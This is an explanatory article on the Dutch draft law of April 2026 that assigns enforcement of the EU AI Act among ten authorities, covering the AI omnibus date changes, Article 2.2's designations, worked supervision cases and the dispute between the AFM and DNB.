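# The Dutch draft law on supervising the EU AI Act

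## The draft law of 20 April 2026 and the EU rules behind it

On 20 April 2026 the Dutch government published a draft law that sets out who in the Netherlands would enforce the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. Its title is *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, roughly "AI Regulation Implementation Act". The draft divides the work among ten existing authorities rather than creating a new one, with the largest share for the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), the independent privacy supervisor. The AP would coordinate the work together with the Digital Infrastructure Inspectorate (Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, RDI), which falls under the Minister of Economic Affairs.

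An explanatory memorandum accompanied the draft. On the same day, Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary responsible for the digital economy, set out the plan in a letter to the House of Representatives. The House published the letter as *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) (the April letter). Aerdts was also writing on behalf of six other members of the government, from the ministries of the Interior, Justice, Finance, Social Affairs, Health and Infrastructure.

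Anyone could comment on the draft until 1 June 2026, according to *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open* (2026), a notice on the government news site Digital Government. Officials at the economic ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering noted that laws implementing EU rules need no public consultation, but thought one desirable because AI attracts so much public attention. Under "entry into force" the draft has only the letters "PM", the Dutch drafting mark for something to fill in later, and the article on registering high-risk systems in critical infrastructure is equally empty. After the consultation, the bill still had to go through the cabinet, the Council of State (which advises on all bills) and both houses of parliament before it could become law.

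### Why a directly applicable regulation needs a Dutch law

An EU regulation applies in every member state without national legislation. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties bind Dutch companies and public bodies directly as they start to apply. They also bind foreign companies, because Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, whether or not they are based in the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording of that article.

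The EU AI Act leaves each member state to choose its enforcers and set rules on penalties. Loyens & Loeff therefore write in *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement* that the Act's effectiveness in practice depends partly on national implementation. A Dutch authority can demand documents, inspect premises or impose fines under the Act only if a Dutch statute gives it that task.

Aerdts acknowledged in the April letter that this statute would probably come later than the Act requires. The government had accepted the delay to design the supervision carefully. The duties apply even without the law, but until it takes effect the intended authorities have neither the formal task of supervising compliance nor the accompanying powers.

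Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of photographs of faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Without the implementing law, no Dutch supervisor can fine a company under the AI Act for doing this. The AP could still use its wide powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, against unlawful processing of personal data for algorithms. The consumer authority ACM can likewise step in when a firm uses algorithms to mislead consumers. The enforcement gap is therefore widest where a system breaks the AI Act without breaking any law that a Dutch supervisor already enforces.

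### What the AI Act regulates

The Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, or on the deployer, who uses it professionally. The Act calls both of them "operators", along with others in the supply chain, such as importers and distributors.

At the top of the scale stand the prohibited practices, such as the scraping of faces just described. Below them come high-risk AI systems, which companies may sell and use if they meet requirements on matters like data quality, risk management and human oversight. A system can become high-risk in two ways:

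- Under Annex I, because it is itself a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo an outside assessment. Certain medical devices are an example.
- Under Annex III, because of what people use it for. The annex names eight fields with about thirty uses between them, among them the assessment of students in education.

A provider who concludes that a system in one of the eight Annex III fields poses no significant risk may treat it as not high-risk. The provider must write down that assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to a supervisor on request.

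Transparency duties apply to a wider group of systems. For instance, the provider of a chatbot must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. Finally, the Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which developers can build into many different applications. The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, and member states do not have to appoint an authority for them.

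The categories overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk because it is used in recruitment, its provider must disclose that it is a chatbot, and it may run on a model for which another company is accountable to the European Commission. Cases like this cause much of the difficulty in dividing supervision.

### The roles a member state must fill

Each member state must appoint one or more market surveillance authorities, a term from product safety law, to supervise everything outside the Commission's remit. These authorities check whether AI systems, and the people who make or use them, comply with the Act, and intervene in cases of non-compliance. The Act limits the state's choice of authority in some areas. For regulated products and financial institutions, the existing supervisor is the default, and a state that wants another must give reasons. For law enforcement,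 migration, the courts and democratic processes, the Act sets special conditions, particularly on independence.

Some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside assessor before they may go on the market. A notifying authority decides which assessors are qualified, reports them to the Commission and monitors them afterwards. Once reported, the assessors are called "notified bodies". Of the eight fields in Annex III, only biometrics includes systems that can require an outside assessor. In the other seven, providers assess their own systems, so the state has no assessors to approve.

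One of the market surveillance authorities must also serve as the single point of contact for the Commission and for anyone in the country with a question about AI supervision. The draft gives this role to the Minister of Economic Affairs, and the RDI would carry it out on the minister's behalf.

The fundamental rights authorities are public bodies that already enforce EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The state does not create or appoint them for the AI Act, but only has to publish a list of them and keep it current. The Netherlands published its list in the autumn of 2024. It includes the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) and the AP in its capacity as privacy supervisor. If the Institute is looking into a complaint that a selection system disadvantages women, it can obtain the documentation that the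 provider had to draw up under the AI Act. Since the summer of 2026, the rules have made clear that the Institute requests this documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The Institute keeps any power it has under other laws to approach a company directly.

### The AI omnibus and the new dates

The EU was still amending the Act while the Dutch consultation was running. The Commission had proposed amendments in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting AI omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

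Its main effect is to postpone the high-risk rules. The European Union's legislators said this was because the technical standards that providers need were late and member states were late in setting up their authorities. The Netherlands was one of those member states, and its draft law appeared more than eight months after the deadline for designating authorities.

The table compares the Act's original timetable with the current one. SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the original timetable. The current one is in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and in the omnibus.

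| What applies | Original date | Date after the AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for designating national authorities | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
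| Two new prohibited practices | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus postponement gives the Dutch parliament until December 2027 to pass the bill before the lack of a supervisor for systems such as exam software matters in practice. It gives parliament no extra time for the bans and the transparency duties, which already apply.

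The new dates also matter for older systems, because a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company starts selling a tool for assessing benefit claims in November 2027, this general rule would let it keep selling the same version after December without meeting the new requirements. But because the tool is intended for public authorities, the company and the municipalities that deploy it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

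The new bans cover AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers break the bans if they market a system for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Deployers are liable only if they use a system for that purpose. The Dutch draft needs little change here because it assigns supervision of the Act's whole chapter on prohibited practices, including later additions.

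The duty on AI literacy became lighter. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and the new text states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A supervisor can still ask an employer what it has done, but will find it hard to object that an employee has learned too little.

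The omnibus changed which law sets the AI requirements for machinery by moving it from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Makers of Section A products must meet the Act's requirements directly, alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies to Section B products, and comparable requirements have to be set in the product law itself. The omnibus also obliges the Commission to write AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These changes made parts of the Dutch package out of date. The April letter still lists two inspectorates as AI Act supervisors for machines, and the draft's amendment of the Commodities Act (Warenwet) still refers to the entry since removed from Section A. The same inspectorates already supervise machines under product law, so a manufacturer of industrial robots would probably notice little difference in who inspects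 it.

The legislators also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that only improves convenience or performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that only shortens the waiting time for a lift should therefore stay outside the high-risk category.

The change that affects Dutch supervisors most concerns the Commission's own competence. Aerdts's April letter assigned general-purpose models to the Commission and all other categories to the member states. The original Act already complicated this division by giving the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. Under the omnibus, the AI Office has exclusive competence over such systems, including those where the model and system come from different companies in the same group. The same applies to AI that is, or is part of, a very large online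 platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. Among systems built on a group's own model, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, along with certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

OpenAI, for example, makes both ChatGPT and the model underneath it, so the AI Office judges whether ChatGPT meets the transparency duties. If a Dutch recruitment agency uses ChatGPT to rank applicants, the agency remains under Dutch supervision because it does not belong to OpenAI's group. A Dutch start-up that builds its own hiring tool on OpenAI's model also remains under Dutch supervision. If a Dutch authority suspects that OpenAI is breaking the rules, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office through the single point of contact. The AI Office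 must then say within four months whether it will act.

The April draft contains no exception for these systems. EU law takes precedence over national law, so the AI Office is competent regardless of the Dutch text, and the AP's remit is smaller than the draft suggested. Aerdts had promised to work changes from the omnibus into the bill where necessary and possible. A change seems necessary here, if only to keep companies from misreading the bill.

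### No national rules on top

The government's stated aim is a "pure and low-burden" implementation. Puck van den Bosch of the law firm Bird & Bird, in a note that Conventus Law published, explains that this means adding no substantive rules unless strictly necessary and keeping the administrative burden as low as possible where the Act leaves member states a choice. Van den Bosch adds that the Netherlands has not used the limited exceptions in the Act to impose requirements of its own. One of these exceptions allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers whose employers use AI.

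The text of the draft largely supports this. It defines "provider", "AI system" and "operator" by reference to the AI Act. Where a member state may choose the language in which providers hand over their documentation, the draft allows Dutch or English, so foreign companies do not have to translate it into Dutch. One article directly requires providers to ensure that the documentation of a high-risk system remains available to the authorities even after a bankruptcy, but the AI Act itself obliges member states to arrange this.

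It is harder to judge whether the draft is "low-burden" than whether it is "pure". The draft would let market surveillance authorities charge operators for costs connected with the use of their powers, at rates that a later ministerial regulation would set. A company's supervision costs therefore depend partly on figures that were not available during the consultation. The substantive duties are the same for a provider in Eindhoven as for one in Munich, and the Dutch parliament can do little to soften them. It mainly decides which authority enforces those duties, how independent that authority is, and what powers and money it has.

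## Which authority supervises what

The draft assigns AI supervision to the authority that already oversees the product or sector, or to the AP if no existing supervisor fits. Aerdts set out this rule in the April letter, which the House filed in its series *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie* (2026). The AP and the RDI had recommended much the same in their joint *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024), and the government adopted most of that advice.

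The government wants companies to keep their existing supervisor where possible. The health care inspectorate, the IGJ, would for example continue to supervise a maker of medical devices that adds AI to its products. The government prefers to assign new supervisory work to one authority, so that knowledge of AI builds up there. Manipulation by AI, for instance, can occur in any sector, including those without their own supervisor, and often involves personal data, which the AP already oversees.

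The rule leaves room for judgement about when a supervisor "fits". The AP would supervise recruitment software and AI for triaging emergency patients, even though the Netherlands Labour Inspectorate (NLA) knows the world of work and the IGJ knows hospitals. According to Aerdts, these fields fall wholly or partly outside the remit of any one supervisor. Dividing them among sector inspectorates would mean widening each inspectorate's mandate and having each one learn about AI and market surveillance from scratch. But the AP will often know less about the setting in which a system operates, so Aerdts expects it to make working arrangements with the sector supervisors.

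### Article 2.2 and the product laws

Article 2.2 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* contains the main list of market surveillance authorities. It assigns supervision of the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the AI literacy duty, and then of the Annex III fields one by one.

Article 1.2 excludes high-risk systems under Annex I from the draft's own chapters on designation and enforcement. Chapter 8 instead adds them to five existing product laws: the Telecommunications Act (for radio equipment), the Commodities Act, the Cableway Installations Act, the Medical Devices Act and the Pleasure Craft Act. These laws already provide for inspections and penalties, so for a lift manufacturer, the AI rules would extend a regime it already knows.

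Article 1.2 removes only the high-risk rules from the main list. The prohibitions and the transparency and AI literacy duties stay under Article 2.2, whatever product the AI is built into. One product can therefore have one supervisor for its safety and another for the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI.

Four of the five amendments explicitly name a market surveillance authority for AI. The fifth, to the Commodities Act, which covers toys, lifts and most other products on the list, lets "Our Minister" impose fines but does not say who supervises. The NLA and the food and consumer product authority, the NVWA, would have to derive their competence from other rules under that act. The amendment of the Pleasure Craft Act contains a new definition of a high-risk system that wrongly refers to item 8 of Annex I, Section A, which covers cableways, instead of item 3, which covers boats.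 The drafters probably copied the wording from the cableway amendment.

The table combines the authorities in Aerdts's letter with the draft's provisions. It leaves out machinery, which the AI omnibus has since moved to Section B of Annex I. ILT is the inspectorate for transport and the environment.

| Subject | Authority | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions | Art. 2.2(1)(a) |
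| Prohibited practices | AP; AFM and DNB for financial institutions | Art. 2.2(1)(b) |
| Transparency duties | AP; AFM for financial institutions | Art. 2.2(1)(e) |
| **Annex III** | | |
| 1. Biometrics | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 2° |
| 3. Education and vocational training | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
| 4. Recruitment and personnel management | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
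| 5(a). Public benefits and services | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
| 5(b). Creditworthiness | AFM and DNB; AP outside financial services | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 3° |
| 5(c). Pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB; AP outside financial services | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 3° |
| 5(d). Emergency services and triage | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
| 6. Law enforcement | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
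| 8(a). Administration of justice | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; chair of the Council of State's judicial division | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 4° |
| 8(b). Democratic processes | AP | Art. 2.2(1)(c), 1° |
| **Annex I, Section A** | | |
| Toys and gas appliances | NVWA | Art. 8.3 |
| Lifts, pressure equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres | NLA | Art. 8.3 |
| Personal protective equipment | NVWA (consumers), NLA (professional use) | Art. 8.3 |
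| Radio equipment | RDI | Art. 8.2 |
| Cableways and pleasure craft | ILT | Arts. 8.5 and 8.9 |
| Medical devices, including in-vitro diagnostics | IGJ | Art. 8.6 |

The financial rows follow the draft law, which differs slightly from the letter. In the letter, Aerdts assigned supervision of the prohibitions in the financial sector to the AFM alone, and supervision of the transparency duties in that sector to the AFM and DNB together.

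Some systems belong in two rows of the table. Software that decides which emergency patient a doctor sees first would fall to the AP as a triage system, but it may itself also be a medical device, which would fall to the IGJ. One reason Aerdts gave for keeping Annex I with the existing inspectorates was to avoid having several supervisors for one product. The draft achieves that only for products that fall under Annex I alone.

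### Ten authorities or eight

Published accounts differ on the number of supervisors. Aerdts's letter lists ten: the AP, RDI, AFM, DNB, ILT, NVWA, NLA, IGJ, the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the chair of the judicial division of the Council of State. *Legislative proposal* (De Wijs, 2026) also counts ten. Loyens & Loeff, drawing on the explanatory memorandum, puts the number at eight but names all ten. The Bird & Bird note on Conventus Law says "all eight designated" authorities run the regulatory sandbox (the advice programme for developers) and treats the courts separately.

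The lower figure most likely leaves out the two judicial officers, since exactly eight remain without them. There is a case for excluding them, because they lack the powers of an ordinary market surveillance authority. The draft exempts them from its whole chapter on investigation and fines to protect the independence of the courts. ICTRecht, a Dutch legal consultancy, noted in *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities* that the total depends on the counting method.

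Ten nevertheless matches the legal text, because Article 2.2 designates both judicial officers as market surveillance authorities in the same list as the AP. The difference could matter in practice, since Article 4.1 makes "the market surveillance authorities" jointly responsible for the sandbox, with no exception for the courts' supervisors. Read literally, this would require the procurator general to help run an advice programme for start-ups. If the government intends eight participants, the article should exclude the two judicial officers.

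Article 2.2 lists only seven of the ten authorities, although De Wijs places all ten there. The seven are the AP, the AFM, DNB, two ministers and the two judicial officers. The ministers are listed in place of the RDI and the ILT. The NVWA, NLA and IGJ get their role from the product laws.

### Ministers in the text, inspectorates in practice

The draft does not name the RDI. Article 2.2 instead assigns supervision of critical infrastructure to "Our Minister" and the Minister of Infrastructure, and Article 2.3 makes "Our Minister" the single point of contact. The draft also omits the ILT, NVWA and NLA, so the IGJ is the only one of the five inspectorates in Aerdts's letter that it names.

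A Dutch inspectorate is part of a ministry and usually has no statutory powers of its own. Dutch laws customarily give the power to the minister, and the inspectorate's officials exercise it in the minister's name. If the RDI investigated an electricity company and decided on a fine, the fine would legally be the minister's. The Dutch bill for the EU's rules on the cybersecurity of digital products, published in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2025), also names "Our Minister" as the market surveillance authority. The ministry still asked the RDI whether the rules were workable and enforceable, and the RDI answered in *Resultaat UHT Uitvoeringswet verordening cyberweerbaarheid* (2025).

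The draft law names the AP, the AFM and DNB because they stand outside the ministries and hold their own powers. The AFM is legally a foundation and DNB a public limited company.

For medical devices, the draft splits the role of market surveillance authority between the inspector-general of the IGJ, who supervises, and the minister, who enforces. IGJ officials would therefore check whether a manufacturer of diagnostic software complies, and the minister would have the power to fine it.

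The phrase "Our Minister" also refers to different ministers in different laws. It means the Minister of Economic Affairs in the draft itself, but the Minister of Infrastructure in the Cableway Installations Act and the Pleasure Craft Act.

ICTRecht read the arrangement as giving political responsibility to the minister and technical work to the RDI. Companies will mostly deal with the RDI, whose staff would answer their questions and inspect their systems. But the RDI's position depends on the minister's decisions. Under Article 3.1, each market surveillance authority appoints its own inspectors and announces this in the *Staatscourant*. A later minister could give the work to another service without asking parliament to change the act, which would be impossible with the AP's tasks. The arrangement also raises the question of how independent such inspectors are from their minister.

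### What ministerial regulations must still settle

Several entries in Article 2.2 name more than one authority without dividing the work between them. Article 2.2(2) leaves that to ministerial regulations, which a minister can adopt without a vote in parliament. The Minister of Economic Affairs would make them in agreement with the other ministers concerned. They must settle two matters:

- which categories of operators fall to the AP, the AFM or DNB for AI literacy, the prohibitions, the transparency duties, creditworthiness and insurance
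- which categories of critical infrastructure fall to the RDI and which to the ILT

Until these regulations exist, the bill's wording would allow the central bank, DNB, to take action against a web shop for manipulative AI. Article 2.2 designates DNB for the AI Act's whole chapter on prohibited practices, without limiting it to banks or insurers. Nobody intends this result, which arises because much of the actual division of supervision is set outside the bill.

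In its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May 2026, the Dutch Banking Association (NVB) warned that it may remain unclear in individual cases which supervisor has jurisdiction. According to the NVB, the explanatory memorandum acknowledges that the fields of supervision are not always clearly separated and leaves the exact division to later regulations. The NVB expects the uncertainty could last until those regulations exist. Christian Democrat (CDA) members of parliament raised a similar concern in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions about Aerdts's letter. They asked how companies, citizens and institutions would know which supervisor to turn to.

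Keeping such detail out of a statute makes sense because the categories of financial firms and critical infrastructure change, and a minister can adjust a regulation faster than parliament can amend an act. But a regulation under Article 2.2(2) can only narrow a designation already in the act. The minister can choose between the AP, the AFM and DNB where the act names all three, but cannot add the AFM where it names only the AP. Anyone who objects to those parts of the table therefore has to persuade parliament to change them.

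### Who approves the outside assessors

For biometric systems, Article 2.1 makes the Minister of Economic Affairs the notifying authority, and RDI officials would do the work. A certification company that wants to assess emotion-recognition software would apply to them. Members of the PRO party asked Aerdts which outside assessors would be designated. Assessors put themselves forward, so the government has no list to draw up. Under Article 2.2(1)(d), the minister would also enforce the AI Act's duties on assessors once they are at work.

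Article 2.1 excludes biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The AI Act does not allow a private assessor for these systems, so the market surveillance authority, which in the Netherlands would be the AP, has to assess them itself. If a company developed facial recognition for the police and needed an outside assessment, the AP would examine the system before its introduction and supervise it afterwards. It would then have to judge problems in a system it had approved itself.

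For products under Annex I, the current notifying authorities keep their role. The Minister of Health has this role for toys, gas appliances and medical devices; the Minister of Social Affairs for lifts and pressure equipment; the Minister of Infrastructure for pleasure craft and cableways; and the Minister of Economic Affairs for radio equipment.

Providers in the other seven fields of Annex III assess their own systems. According to the preamble to the AI Act, the EU legislators wanted to limit outside assessment, at least in the first phase, because professional certifiers were experienced in product safety, while a system that ranks pupils or job applicants poses different kinds of risk. Even in biometrics, a provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied the official technical standards.

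The division in Article 2.2 matters more when providers assess their own systems. An independent assessor checks a lift with an AI safety component before people use it, but the AP may well be the first outsider to look at the provider's documentation for exam software, and pupils may already be using the software by then.

### Four cases

If an employment agency buys software that ranks applicants by their CVs, the AP is the competent authority under Article 2.2(1)(c), 1°, because recruitment falls under point 4 of Annex III. The AP supervises both the agency and the developer, since each authority supervises the development, sale and use of systems in its field. If the software also interviews applicants as a chatbot, the AP supervises the transparency duty as well, under Article 2.2(1)(e).

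The AP would still supervise the ranking tool if a bank used it to hire staff. The NVB objected that the AFM and DNB were the logical supervisors because they know the sector, and pointed out that the duties for Annex III systems are the same in every field. It also cited Article 74(6) of the AI Act, which refers to the financial supervisors. But that provision covers AI that a financial institution uses in direct connection with its financial services, and hiring staff is not a financial service. The uniform duties also support the draft's choice, because it makes sense for the same authority to check a bank and a supermarket if both must meet the same requirements when they select staff. The draft seems to follow the better reading of the Act, although it gives banks an additional supervisor.

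A doll that talks with a child through a built-in language model and a Wi-Fi connection is an Annex I product, so it is high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers may assess many toys themselves, so many talking dolls will not be high-risk. If a doll is high-risk, the NVWA is the intended supervisor. Article 1.2 removes the doll from the main list, and Article 8.3 places the high-risk rules in the Commodities Act but does not name the NVWA.

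The RDI may be competent under the amended Telecommunications Act, because the doll is also radio equipment. The AP supervises the duty to make clear that the child is talking to a machine, whether or not the doll is high-risk (Article 2.2(1)(e)). The AP would also act if the doll exploited the child's age to influence the child's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm (Article 2.2(1)(b)). Three authorities could therefore supervise the same toy. Members of the JA21 party asked Aerdts which supervisor takes the lead when powers overlap. Neither Article 2.2 nor the amended product laws contain a rule for that.

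Software that controls a power grid falls under point 2 of Annex III if it serves as a safety component, for instance by disconnecting part of the network to prevent an overload, but a program that only forecasts electricity prices does not. For the safety software, Article 2.2(1)(c), 2° names both the Minister of Economic Affairs and the Minister of Infrastructure. The letter assigns critical infrastructure to "RDI or ILT", depending on the domain, and the Bird & Bird note on Conventus Law lists the sectors as digital infrastructure, energy, roads and drinking water. The RDI will probably supervise the grid, since it already oversees the digital security of energy companies, while the ILT is the more natural choice for roads and drinking water. The draft itself names no inspectorate, so a grid operator cannot yet tell from it where to report a problem. Only the ministerial regulation can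 make this certain.

The AP supervises AI that a municipality uses to decide who receives social assistance. Assessing eligibility for public benefits falls under point 5(a) of Annex III, which Article 2.2(1)(c), 1° assigns to the AP. The AP supervises both the company that supplies the system and the municipality that uses it. If the municipality builds the system itself, it has the duties of both provider and deployer. If the system amounted to social scoring, which the AI Act prohibits, the AP would supervise that too, under Article 2.2(1)(b).

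The AP also supervises how the municipality handles personal data, but under privacy law. This matters when the municipality uses a fixed set of rules that officials wrote by hand, such as a formula that flags every applicant above a certain income. Such a formula is generally not an AI system within the meaning of the Act, in which case the AP cannot supervise it under Article 2.2 but keeps its powers under the GDPR. A resident who has lost a benefit can complain to the AP whether or not the municipality used an AI system, but the rules the AP can apply will differ.

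## The division between the two financial supervisors

Dutch financial supervision follows a "twin peaks" model, in which two supervisors watch the same firms for different reasons. The AFM supervises conduct, checking whether firms treat their customers fairly and inform them honestly. DNB, the central bank, is the prudential supervisor, which means it checks whether firms are financially sound. If a bank grants mortgages that are too large, the AFM is concerned with the harm to families who cannot repay, and DNB with the bank's losses if many families cannot.

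The two supervisors also divide licensing. Broadly, DNB licenses banks, insurers and pension funds, while the AFM licenses financial advisers, intermediaries, investment firms and lenders that are not banks. The AFM still supervises how banks treat their customers, even though DNB licenses them.

The government's plan for the AI Act combines these two principles. The AFM would supervise all financial firms, including banks, for some duties, while for others a firm would deal only with the supervisor that licensed it. The fullest description of this arrangement is in the AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026), the implementation test it sent to Finance Minister Eelco Heinen on 11 June 2026.

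### Three accounts of the division

The April letter from the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), Article 2.2 of the draft and the AFM's test describe the division differently. The table shows who supervises financial firms according to each. The AP appears in every row of the Article 2.2 column because that article also covers other companies.

| Duty | April letter | Article 2.2 | AFM's test |
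|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities (Art. 5(1)(a) and (b) of the AI Act) | AFM | AP, AFM, DNB | AFM |
| Ban on social scoring and on certain predictions of crime (Art. 5(1)(c) and (d)) | AP | AP, AFM, DNB | AFM, at least partly with DNB |
| Other prohibited practices | AP | AP, AFM, DNB | Not among the AFM's tasks |
| Transparency | AFM and DNB | AP, AFM | AFM |
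| Credit scoring | AFM and DNB | AP, AFM, DNB | AFM or DNB, depending on the licence |
| Pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB | AP, AFM, DNB | AFM for agents authorised to act for insurers |
| AI literacy | Not mentioned | AP, AFM, DNB | AFM for firms it licenses |

Aerdts assigned only the first two prohibitions to the AFM and left the rest to the AP. The reason given in the April letter was that the AFM already enforces laws that protect consumers from manipulation and exploitation by financial firms, such as the rules against misleading information. The AFM lists four prohibitions and says it would share responsibility with DNB for certain forms of profiling, risk assessment and crime prediction.

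The difference could matter to a lender that rejected applicants because of unrelated behaviour on social media, which might amount to social scoring. The AP would investigate according to the letter, but a financial supervisor would do so according to the AFM. The draft's articles contain no list of four prohibitions, so the AFM probably took the list from the explanatory memorandum or from its contacts with the ministries.

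The letter is also internally inconsistent. Its text names only the AFM for prohibited practices, but a footnote to its diagram of the system, the Kabinet's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, names the AFM and DNB together.

The letter names both supervisors for transparency, because financial firms already have duties to inform their customers. The draft leaves out DNB, and the AFM concludes that it would be the only supervisor here, even for firms with a DNB licence. The letter and the draft appeared on the same day, so the difference looks more like an oversight than a change of policy. The draft's version fits the twin peaks model better, since telling customers they are talking to a machine is a matter of conduct.

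### What the ministerial regulation can settle

If parliament passed Article 2.2 unchanged, DNB would have no role in transparency. A ministerial regulation cannot add a supervisor, so the government would have to amend the bill to carry out the arrangement described in the letter.

The regulation would settle most of the remaining questions, such as which lenders fall to the AFM and which to DNB, presumably with the Finance Minister's agreement. But it may not be enough to settle how the two supervisors divide the prohibitions. Under Article 2.2(2) of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, the Minister of Economic Affairs limits each designation to "categories of operators". The minister could therefore assign banks to the AFM, but the article does not mention dividing the prohibitions. Read literally, it allows neither the letter's split after the second prohibition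 nor the AFM's split after the fourth. If the government wants either split, putting it in the act would be safer.

On the related question of transparency, the NVB, the banks' association, could not tell from the explanatory memorandum whether the AFM would supervise a firm because it is a financial institution or because it is providing a financial service. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer job applicants, for example, is not providing them with a financial service. The phrase "categories of operators" suggests that supervision depends on the type of firm, and the AFM likewise expects to check chatbots at all licence holders. But the letter gives the existing duties to inform customers as the reason for involving the financial supervisors, which suggests that supervision depends on the service.

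The NVB also assumed that the AFM and DNB would divide supervision of AI literacy in the same way as the other duties, and asked for confirmation. The AFM's test suggests otherwise for banks, because the licence determines who supervises AI literacy but not who supervises transparency.

### A bank with a chatbot and a credit score

Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions and an AI system to score loan applicants. On the AFM's reading of the draft, the AFM would check whether the chatbot makes clear that it is a machine, and would act if the chatbot manipulated customers into loans that harmed them.

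DNB would check the credit score against the high-risk rules, because DNB licenses the bank. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027, and only to scores of natural persons, so they do not cover a model that rates companies. The AP would remain the bank's privacy supervisor. The NVB points out that the AP could also act as a fundamental rights authority, for instance by requesting information through the AFM or DNB if the AP suspected discrimination.

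The chatbot's transparency duty already applies (Monterie, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*, 2026), but the AFM cannot enforce it until the implementing law designates the AFM as a supervisor.

The transparency duty rests on the chatbot's provider, which may not be the bank. If the bank bought the chatbot from a software company that sells it under its own name, that company must comply, and it has no financial licence. If supervision is divided by category of operator, the case could then go to the AP, even though the chatbot serves a bank's customers. The regulation should specify who supervises both these suppliers and the companies that sell credit-scoring software to banks.

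If the lender were instead a consumer credit company licensed by the AFM, the AFM would check the chatbot, the credit score and the staff's AI literacy, and DNB would have no role. The company might use the same scoring model as the bank, under the same rules, but a different authority would judge it. The AFM acknowledges this problem and says the two supervisors must agree on when a system is high-risk and when a firm has broken the Act.

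The supervisor of a shop or telecom company is harder to determine. The April letter assigns credit scoring for non-financial services to the AP, so the AP would probably supervise a telecom company that uses AI to predict whether a new subscriber will pay the monthly bill. The AP would also check the company's chatbot.

If the company lends customers the money to buy a telephone, it may be providing a financial service, and which authority supervises its AI could depend on whether it needs an AFM licence for that. The AFM expected to start supervising providers of short-term credit in November 2026, under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. That change in consumer credit law could move a shop that offers deferred payment from the AP's supervision to the AFM's, even if its AI and the AI Act stay the same.

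### The AFM's objection

The AFM supports much of the draft but objects to its own share of the work. It explained the objection in a consultation response of 1 June 2026 and summarised it in the test ten days later. It wants the law to designate both supervisors for the prohibitions and for the high-risk rules, with each acting within its own role. At a bank, the AFM would then examine how credit scores affect applicants, while DNB would examine how they affect the bank.

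The AFM bases this on the AI Act's purpose of promoting trustworthy AI and protecting fundamental rights. It counts consumer protection among those rights and concludes that the Act protects the same interests as a conduct supervisor does. It argues that the draft departs from both the Act's aims and the twin peaks model, and so hinders effective supervision.

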